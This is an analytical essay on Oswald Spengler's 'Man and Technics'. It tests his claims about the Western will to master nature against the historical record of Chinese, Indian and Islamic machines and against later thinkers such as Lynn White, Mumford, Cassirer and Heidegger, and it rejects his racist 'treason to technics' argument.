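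Other German critics of industry still hoped to control it. Farrenkopf mentions Wilhelm Heinrich Riehl, who wanted the state to preserve areas of wilderness, and the economist Werner Sombart, who saw capitalism as a wild animal that needed reins. In France, the philosopher Henri Bergson hoped in 1932 that a new mysticism would guide the machine. *The problem of technique*, a study in Spanish that compares Bergson with Spengler, finds that Spengler's fatalism divides them. But Spengler contradicts this fatalism at one point when he calls it a mistake that the industrial nations taught their methods to the rest of the world, since that implies they could have chosen not to.

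### The creature against its creator

For Spengler the machine is "a spiritual and intellectual necessity, but not a vital one". He thinks Western people need it to express what they are, though nobody needs it to live. He says they cannot look at a waterfall without thinking of electric power, or at a herd of cattle without thinking of meat, and that they carry out a technical idea whether or not it has any point. He may be right about how the machine began, but his own evidence suggests that by 1931 people needed it to live, because coal and industry had produced a population that only industry could feed. Today factory-made fertiliser helps grow the food of nearly half the world's people.

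Spengler uses the machine's revolt against its creator as a metaphor for this dependence. In his view, everyone must now go where technology leads, whether they notice it or not, like a fallen charioteer whose own horses drag him to death.

Spengler also argues that industry sets people against one another. Those who joined the first great enterprises knew their purpose, but a modern worker makes parts of things whose purpose he never learns, and he comes to hate the leaders who enjoy their work. Spengler thinks such workers multiply because machines create more work than they save, and that their mutiny ranges from sabotage and strikes to suicide. He is persuasive about the emptiness of factory work, as Marx was before him, but when he claims that machines create more work, he counts the workers and ignores their hours. Germany had introduced the eight-hour day in 1918, and the average German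 worker now works less than half as many hours a year as in 1870.

Spengler also thought that machines had begun to defeat their own purpose. He wrote that the great cities had so many cars that people moved faster on foot, and that in Argentina and Java small farmers' horse-drawn ploughs were replacing motor ploughs. He recognized early that traffic makes cars less useful. But he misread the return to horse-drawn ploughs, which probably happened because farm prices had collapsed, and tractors later took over in Argentina.

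Spengler's short passage on the damage to nature has since attracted the most attention. He writes that within a few decades most of the great forests had been turned into newsprint, and that their loss was changing the climate and threatening the farming of whole populations. He adds that hunters and settlers had nearly wiped out the bison and many other species, and had brought the native peoples of North America and Australia close to extinction. Farrenkopf argues that Spengler virtually anticipated the ecological crisis that the public noticed in the 1960s, and adds acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect to Spengler's examples.

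That gives Spengler too much credit. Most of the great forests had not gone, and farming has cleared far more of them than paper mills have. He worried about climatic change caused by felling trees, but he does not mention the warming effect of burning coal, which the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896. The American diplomat George Perkins Marsh had described the harm done by deforestation at book length in 1864. The bison even counts against Spengler, because by 1931 conservationists had bred a few hundred survivors back into herds of many thousands. Farrenkopf points out that Spengler never proposed anything of the sort himself.

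Spengler thought that this apparatus depended on a small group of outstanding organisers, inventors and engineers, perhaps a hundred thousand in all. He called it nonsense to fear that coal would run out, since such people would always find another source of power. He worried more about the supply of these people. In the second volume of *The Decline of the West* he had imagined the best minds coming to see the machine as satanic and caring more for their souls. He called this the step from Roger Bacon to Bernard of Clairvaux, the twelfth-century abbot and mystic. In *Man and Technics* he reports that it has begun, with the gifted turning to sport, spiritualism and Indian philosophy, and employers noticing weaker recruits. He therefore expected people to renounce technology out of weariness rather than wisdom.

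The weariness Spengler predicted did not come, or at least not when he expected it. *Remembering Igor R. Shafarevich* (2025), an essay on the Russian mathematician, calls the twentieth century a time of rise for science, although Shafarevich suspected that Spengler had only been too early. Indian philosophy did not keep people from technical work either. Oppenheimer learned Sanskrit in the 1930s and read the *Bhagavad Gita* in the original, and he later directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

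Some writers have recently applied Spengler's ideas to artificial intelligence, though more to the society that adopts it than to the people who build it. Daniel de Liever, in VoegelinView's *The Real Battle of AI*, calls it the last step of Spengler's machine culture, in which people give up their creative powers for comfort. The novelist Paul Kingsnorth devotes a chapter of *Against the Machine* (2025) to *The Decline of the West*, but Hoyt, in *Is AI the Anti-Christ?* (2026), objects that Kingsnorth relies on Spengler for more than he can support. Sargeant (2026), in *AI’s Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, comes closest to Spengler's portrait of the inventor by charging that the builders want to "build God". The parallel holds for ambition but not for foresight. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that named human extinction as a risk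 of AI, and their companies went on building it. They had foreseen a possible harm, which Spengler thought nobody could do, but he would have expected them to continue anyway.

### Achilles and the soldier of Pompeii

Spengler takes his advice for the end from Achilles, who chose to die young and famous at Troy rather than sail home to a long and obscure life. Spengler writes that there is no way back and that "Optimism is cowardice." His last image is a Roman soldier whose bones lay before a door in Pompeii because his superiors had forgotten to relieve him when Vesuvius erupted. Spengler considers holding a lost position like that, without hope, the one honourable end that nobody can take away.

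Neither figure fits the argument well. Achilles had a choice, which Spengler has just denied to everyone else, and in the *Odyssey* his ghost says he would rather be a poor man's farmhand than king of all the dead. The story of the soldier is probably a legend, since the sentry box where guides used to place him was a tomb. He also doesn't suit a book about beasts of prey, because he obeys orders and had no part in causing the eruption. De Liever, in VoegelinView, turns the charge of cowardice back on Spengler, arguing that people who believe they can do nothing have excused themselves from responsibility.

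Scholars disagree about how to interpret this stance. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, whose 1952 book Farrenkopf considers the standard critical study in English, gave *Man and Technics* three pages. He judged it the least successful of Spengler's works as a piece of thinking. He noticed that its tone was darker than that of the others but attributed this largely to emphasis. The last chapter supports that explanation, because the monks, the perpetual motion machine and the hundred thousand engineers had all appeared nine years earlier in *The Decline of the West*.

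Farrenkopf replies that Hughes wrote before editors had published Spengler's letters and late notes, and he finds in the book a new and apocalyptic philosophy of history. He relies on the passages where Spengler calls the history of mankind as a whole tragic, compares its quickening pace to a stone bounding towards an abyss, and announces the fifth act. These passages change more than Spengler's emphasis, because in *The Decline of the West* cultures rose and fell without any common end. But Spengler still allows that one more culture may arise between the Vistula and the Amur, as Farrenkopf concedes in a note. Spengler also expects the railways to lie forgotten one day like the Roman roads, which fits his earlier cyclical view.

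On a friendlier reading, Spengler was answering the charge of pessimism and presenting technology as the highest expression of human thought and creativity. His pages on the inventor's joy support this reading, as does his scorn for people who rank a novel above an aircraft engine. Swer (2019), in *The Revolt against Reason*, finds a similar hope in *The Decline of the West*, where technology is one of the few fields still free of decline. Swer interprets that book as saying that the West had become estranged from its own technology and might delay its end by coming to terms with it. By 1931 Spengler no longer held out hope of a delay. He could still admire invention while expecting it to end in ruin, because he never judged an act by its results.

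## Is the will to master nature Western, and is religion its source?

Spengler's inventor, who creates regardless of the consequences, belongs to the modern West. But most of *Man and Technics* is about people who lived long before the West existed.

### A human drive or a Western one

Spengler attributes the will to be master to all mankind, but he reserves the urge to enslave nature's forces for Faustian culture, and does so only in his last chapter. A wish to master nature that all people share cannot explain why factories appeared in Lancashire rather than on the Nile. But if only Westerners have that wish, his long account of man as a beast of prey explains nothing about the machine.

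The difficulty arises partly because Spengler's views changed over time. Swer (2019), in *Technology and the End of Western Civilisation*, interprets Spengler as claiming in the first volume of *The Decline of the West* that the will to power belongs to one culture and that Nietzsche's ideas never reached beyond the Western horizon. By 1931 Spengler had adopted a kind of Social Darwinism and a view of history as a single line of ascent to the West, but he also kept the older claim. Cortina Urdampilleta (2019), in *El problema de la técnica*, a comparison of Spengler with Bergson, suggests that the two claims can be reconciled if Faustian man develops to an unequalled degree a trait that people had before any high culture existed.

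Spengler argues that the West differs in its aim. In his view, the pyramids and the Babylonian temple towers were victories over sheer mass, whereas Western technology is directed at energy and has infinity as its goal. This position is reasonable, because a drive that all people share can still take a local form, just as every people sings but only one tradition wrote fugues.

Spengler's own evidence contradicts the claim that limitless wanting is peculiar to the West. In his chapter on speech, he says of mankind in general that the will is "never satisfied". He could distinguish desire that always returns from a desire to master the whole world, but he would then need documents in which Westerners express the second desire and other peoples with similar skills do not.

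In his review *Spengler Views the Machine Age*, the Dominican friar Victor White rejects the idea that technology is a revolt. He argues that it is natural for man to be artificial, because reason is as much a part of the human animal as appetite. On that view, people everywhere make machines, and only the differences in number and kind need explaining.

### Machines outside Europe

Spengler contrasts his monks with the "idle and unpractical curiosity" of Chinese, Indian, Classical and Arabian scholars. This is plainly wrong about China. In AD 31 the official Du Shi used waterwheels to work the bellows of iron furnaces. In 1313 Wang Zhen described a water-driven machine that spun hemp on 32 spindles. The English biochemist Joseph Needham, whose *Science and Civilisation in China* began to appear in 1954, made such machines widely known in the West.

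Needham and his colleagues also reconstructed the clock, about twelve metres high, that the official Su Song built at Kaifeng around 1090. Water ran steadily into scoops on the rim of a wheel, and only a full scoop could tip the catch that let the wheel advance one step. The wheel turned a model of the heavens and moved wooden figures that announced the hours. Derek de Solla Price's *On the Origin of Clockwork, Perpetual Motion Devices, and the Compass* includes Chinese astronomical machines in the history of the Western clock.

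Spengler knew that the Chinese had made many of the famous inventions before Europe. In the second volume of *The Decline of the West* he replies that they coaxed things out of nature and did not throw themselves on her to exploit her. Su Song's clock fits that description fairly well, since it served the court's astronomers, but the iron furnaces do not. The historian Robert Hartwell put China's iron output in 1078 at about 125,000 tons, far more than England made six centuries later. Others think his figure too high, but producing iron on anything like that scale meant exploiting nature, in Spengler's sense.

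Spengler could find more support in the work of al-Jazari, an engineer who served the rulers of Diyarbakir in what is now Turkey. His book of 1206 describes fifty devices, many of which amused princes, including a clock in the shape of an elephant and a mechanical servant that poured water for washing. But he also designed machines for raising water. In one, a waterwheel drives two opposed pistons, so that one draws water in while the other forces it up a pipe.

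The Indian evidence matters most because it concerns the perpetual motion machine, which Spengler called the secret ideal of Western technology. According to Museo Galileo's *Indian and Arab origins*, the oldest known description comes from the seventh-century mathematician Brahmagupta. He wanted to represent the endless turning of the heavens, and designed a wheel with mercury flowing inside hollow spokes. In the twelfth century Bhaskara curved the spokes. The mercury was meant to pull harder on the falling side by lying further from the axle there. It does lie further out, but there is always more of it on the rising side, and the two effects cancel.

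Sarma (1992), in *Perpetual Motion Machines and their Design*, notes that Brahmagupta's writings reached the Islamic world in the eighth century and may have carried the design there. A thirteenth-century Arabic manuscript shows eight such wheels. Around the same time, the French draughtsman Villard de Honnecourt sketched a wheel driven by swinging mallets and remarked that mercury would also work. His mention of mercury makes an Indian source likely but does not prove one.

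The American medievalist Lynn White accepted that source but still found something distinctive in Europe. The Newsletter (2011) quotes him contrasting India and Islam with thirteenth-century Europe, where he saw widespread interest, attempts at new kinds of motor and "the effort to make it do something useful". In a University of Houston radio essay's simpler version of his argument, the wheel expressed the idea of karma in India, was a curiosity in Baghdad, and became a hoped-for source of power in Europe. The papal court let engineers experiment with such machines between 1393 and 1400, and Konrad Gruter of Werden later described their failures.

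This is the best comparative evidence for Spengler's view, though he did not know about it. But it also conflicts with his account, because Europeans apparently borrowed the idea he thought most their own, and White says they wanted something "useful" from it, a motive Spengler refused to accept. They may simply have needed power, since energy was growing scarce in the thirteenth century. The contrast also depends on which texts survive and who has read them. The article in The Newsletter calls White's conclusions perceptive but his sources limited, and a single Sanskrit or Arabic treatise that put such a wheel to work would weaken White's conclusions.

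### Christianity, the clock and the millowner

In *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (1967), an article in *Science*, White went on to propose a religious cause. He argued that what people do to nature depends on what they believe about themselves. In Genesis, God gives mankind dominion over the earth. Christianity also drove the spirits out of groves and streams, which removed an old reason for leaving those places alone. White knew that Greek Christians read the same Bible without building the same machines, and he answered that Eastern saints contemplated while Western saints acted.

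White and Spengler both trace the will to master nature to the Latin Middle Ages, but they give it opposite motives: White's Christians are obeying God, while Spengler's monks want to take God's place. White also treats belief as the cause, whereas Spengler thought the West had reshaped Christianity to fit its own character.

White's critics have attacked both steps of his argument. The philosopher Robin Attfield understands dominion as stewardship, for which people must answer to God. Jeremy Cohen, who traced the verse through ancient and medieval commentaries in a 1989 book, found that readers seldom took it as permission to exploit nature and cared far more about the command to have children. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan pointed out in 1968 that the Chinese had stripped their hills of forest despite Taoist and Buddhist respect for nature. Tuan's point is the more damaging because it suggests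 that such beliefs may have little effect on how people treat nature.

Other historians explain medieval machines by the way people organised work. The American critic Lewis Mumford, in *Technics and Civilization* (1934), called the clock, rather than the steam engine, the key machine of the industrial age. Benedictine monks needed to keep time because they prayed at fixed hours, and merchants and employers then took up the habit. Mumford agrees with Spengler that the machine owes much to monasteries, but he credits the monks' discipline, which anyone could copy, rather than an ambition to become God.

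The French historian Jean Gimpel, in *The Medieval Machine* (1976), stressed mills and money. The Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England in 1086, lists about 6,000 mills. At Toulouse, investors owned shares in the large watermills on the Garonne, and the owners sued one another over the height of their dams. Gimpel believed as firmly as Spengler that the West was in decline, but he explained such owners by their desire for income from grinding flour, without appealing to a Faustian soul.

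Gimpel also quotes a medieval description of the abbey of Clairvaux, where a river ground the grain, worked the hammers that thickened the cloth and served the tannery. The writer thanks God that the river spares the arms of men and the backs of horses. Clairvaux was the abbey of Bernard, the mystic whom Spengler chose to represent a turn away from the machine.

Adam Lucas, who has studied the mills of medieval England, found little sign that monasteries were clearly ahead of lay landowners in using new machinery, as they should have been if religion had driven its adoption. Most monastic mills ground grain, like everyone else's. Religion probably made machines respectable and gave some clever men time to think about them, but the demand came from people who had grain to grind and rents to collect.

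### Bergson, Cassirer and Heidegger

Bergson also traced the machine to religion, but to a more generous impulse. His hope for a new mysticism set him against Spengler's fatalism. As Cortina Urdampilleta explains, Bergson thought the spirit of invention was as old as mankind but remained weak until people began to want a decent life for everyone, a democratic wish that he traced to the Gospels. In his view, machines were then misused for luxury and war, and they favoured the city over the countryside. Bergson said that technology had enlarged the human body, which now needed a larger soul. He looked to simpler habits and exceptionally forceful moral leaders.

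Bergson compares invention to the Rhône, which seems to mix with Lake Geneva but leaves it as a separate river. He means that invention joined modern science without becoming part of it. The image supports his hope of changing course, but it weakens his historical account, because invention could pass through religion unchanged just as easily. The early steam engine also fits his account badly. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine, and mine owners bought it to reach more coal.

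Like Bergson, Victor White believed that people could steer technology, and he blamed the harm on machines that had developed without moral control. He joked that Spengler had seen a bus following the tram route and concluded that it was a tram. He also pointed out that in Spengler's account people freely choose their tools but never their ends. Every case in which governments have redirected an industry, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, supports Bergson and White.

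The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer went further and saw technology as a path to freedom. Gusejnova (2006), in *Concepts of culture and technology in Germany, 1916-1933*, reports that Cassirer regarded Spengler as an important opponent and set out to reverse his propositions in detail. In his essay "Form und Technik" (1930), Cassirer contrasts the magician, who expects his wish to work directly on the world, with the toolmaker, who has to learn how things behave and wait for what he wants. Cassirer thinks this discipline frees people because they stop confusing the world with their wishes.

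The history of perpetual motion supports Cassirer. In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin imagined a loop of equal balls hung over a wedge with one side twice as long as the other. Four balls lie on the long slope and two on the short one. If either side outweighed the other, the loop would slide round forever, since another ball would replace each one that moved. Stevin thought this was absurd and concluded that the four balls must balance the two. In general, weights W₁ and W₂ on slopes of the same height and of lengths L₁ and L₂ balance when W₁/W₂ = L₁/L₂. Stevin reached this law of mechanics by rejecting perpetual motion, the dream that Spengler thought had inspired all Western machines. Cassirer's argument is weaker for factory work, because a worker who tends one machine all day learns little about nature and has even less freedom to choose.

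Martin Heidegger's view is the closest to Spengler's. He lectured on the first volume of *The Decline of the West* in 1920. According to Swer, both philosophers think that a mathematical picture of the world prepares the way for a science that treats things as calculable, and that this science is already technological before anyone builds an engine. Both also confine the will to power to one age and see modern technology as the sign of that age's end. Heidegger hoped for another beginning, while Spengler expected only a new culture somewhere else.

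Heidegger and Spengler disagree about when the will to master nature began. Heidegger traces it to the early Greeks. If he is right, neither Christianity nor the Gothic monks were its source, and Spengler's line between the Classical and the Faustian disappears. But Swer points out that this leaves Heidegger with a single age covering all of Western history and nothing to compare it with, whereas Spengler can compare several dead cultures. Swer also concludes that, on Heidegger's principles, modern technology could not outlast the outlook that produced it. Spengler likewise says that it could not outlast Faustian culture, and his claim can be tested against the record of other countries.

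### "Treason to technics"

Spengler names three symptoms of the coming collapse: the weariness of the gifted, the revolt of the workers and, most serious in his view, "treason to technics". In the nineteenth century, he says, Western Europe and North America held a monopoly of industry, which rested more on trained minds than on coal, since other regions had coal too. The high wages of white workers depended on that monopoly. Then the "white" peoples gave it away by teaching foreigners in their universities and exporting engineers and methods as well as goods. Within thirty years the Japanese were first-rate technicians, as their war against Russia in 1904–5 showed. Spengler expected low-paid workers in Asia, South America and Africa to ruin Western industry, and he saw the unemployment of 1931 as the start of that ruin.

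Spengler also claims that other peoples feel no inner need for the machine. He says they use it against the West as a man in the woods uses a branch, and predicts they will throw it away when it has served its purpose.

This argument is racist. Spengler treats knowledge as the property of white people and calls sharing it treason, although Europeans themselves had learned papermaking and their numerals from other peoples. He also assumes that the rest of the world should go on supplying raw materials and buying the finished goods. His "coloured" peoples include Russians and some southern Europeans, so the word refers to rivals rather than a biological group, but he still assigns whole populations a fixed character. He calls them cunning and denies that they could ever love a machine for its own sake. Swer notes that Spengler rejected Nazism, but that does not make his reasoning any better.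 Spengler also contradicts himself by saying that "coloured" workers are "at least as clever" as white ones.

Spengler got part of the forecast right, since he saw that industry would move to countries with lower wages and that this would hurt the old industrial districts. China has been the world's largest manufacturer since about 2010, and the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated at least two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. But none of this depends on race. Japanese wages rose to Western levels as the country's industry grew, and German factory workers are far better paid now than when Germany and its neighbours had the monopoly.

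Spengler was also partly right about motives. In the 1840s the Chinese scholar Wei Yuan urged his country to learn the foreigners' techniques to control the foreigners, and Japan's reformers after 1868 wanted "a rich country and a strong army". But European governments thought in much the same way, and Prussian generals, for example, valued railways because they carried troops.

Spengler's claim that non-Western peoples would abandon the machine failed its clearest test in Japan. If industry had been only a weapon against the Western powers, the Japanese had every reason to discard it after their total defeat in 1945. Instead they built cameras and cars, and in 1964 they opened the first high-speed railway. There was already evidence against the claim in 1931. Two years earlier, Platt Brothers of Oldham, a leading British maker of textile machinery, had bought the rights to an automatic loom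 from the Toyoda company.

People outside the West also made original discoveries. In 1935 the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa explained what holds the atomic nucleus together by predicting an unknown particle that carries the force. Spengler thought only a Faustian mind would look for an invisible force acting through space. Tu Youyou won a Nobel Prize in 2015 for a malaria drug that she and her colleagues in China had found with the help of an ancient medical text, and Japanese scientists won two more Nobel Prizes in 2025. By the end of that year China had over 50,000 kilometres of high-speed railway. As of 2026, neither China nor Japan shows any sign of letting its railways fall into disuse as the Roman roads did.

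Spengler could say that Japan and China have become Faustian. But that would mean people can learn a culture, and he would have to give up his claim that only its members can live by it. Or he could say that the end he predicted has not come yet. He gave no date, so nobody can prove him wrong, but the prediction is then not very informative. His economic forecast stands without the racism, and so does the idea that countries industrialise partly out of fear. His charge of "treason" does not, because technical knowledge never belonged to a race.

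Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher who worked on cybernetics in the United States, offers a better explanation of why machines spread to other cultures. In *Maschine, Seele und Weltgeschichte*, he accepts that the inner lives of high cultures are foreign to one another, but he thinks these cultures have one thing in common. Early people believed in magic because they drew no firm line between soul and thing. Every high culture draws that line, though each has its own idea of the soul. A machine is the clearest example of a thing without a soul, so people of any culture can adopt it without committing themselves to a particular idea of what a soul is.

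Günther also denied that the struggle with nature was nearly over. With the machines Spengler knew, people had mastered only dead matter. Computers remember, learn and find proofs, and Günther took this to show that such abilities had never belonged to the soul. He expected a long new age in which people would keep revising their view of what belongs to the soul and learn about themselves as they did so.

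Günther's account fits Japan and China much better than Spengler's does, though Günther exaggerates when he says that the whole world eagerly took up Western technology. In 1877 Chinese officials bought the country's first commercial railway, which British merchants had built near Shanghai, and tore it up. Günther also accepts as fact that only the West developed this kind of machine to its limits, which is what Spengler had set out to explain.
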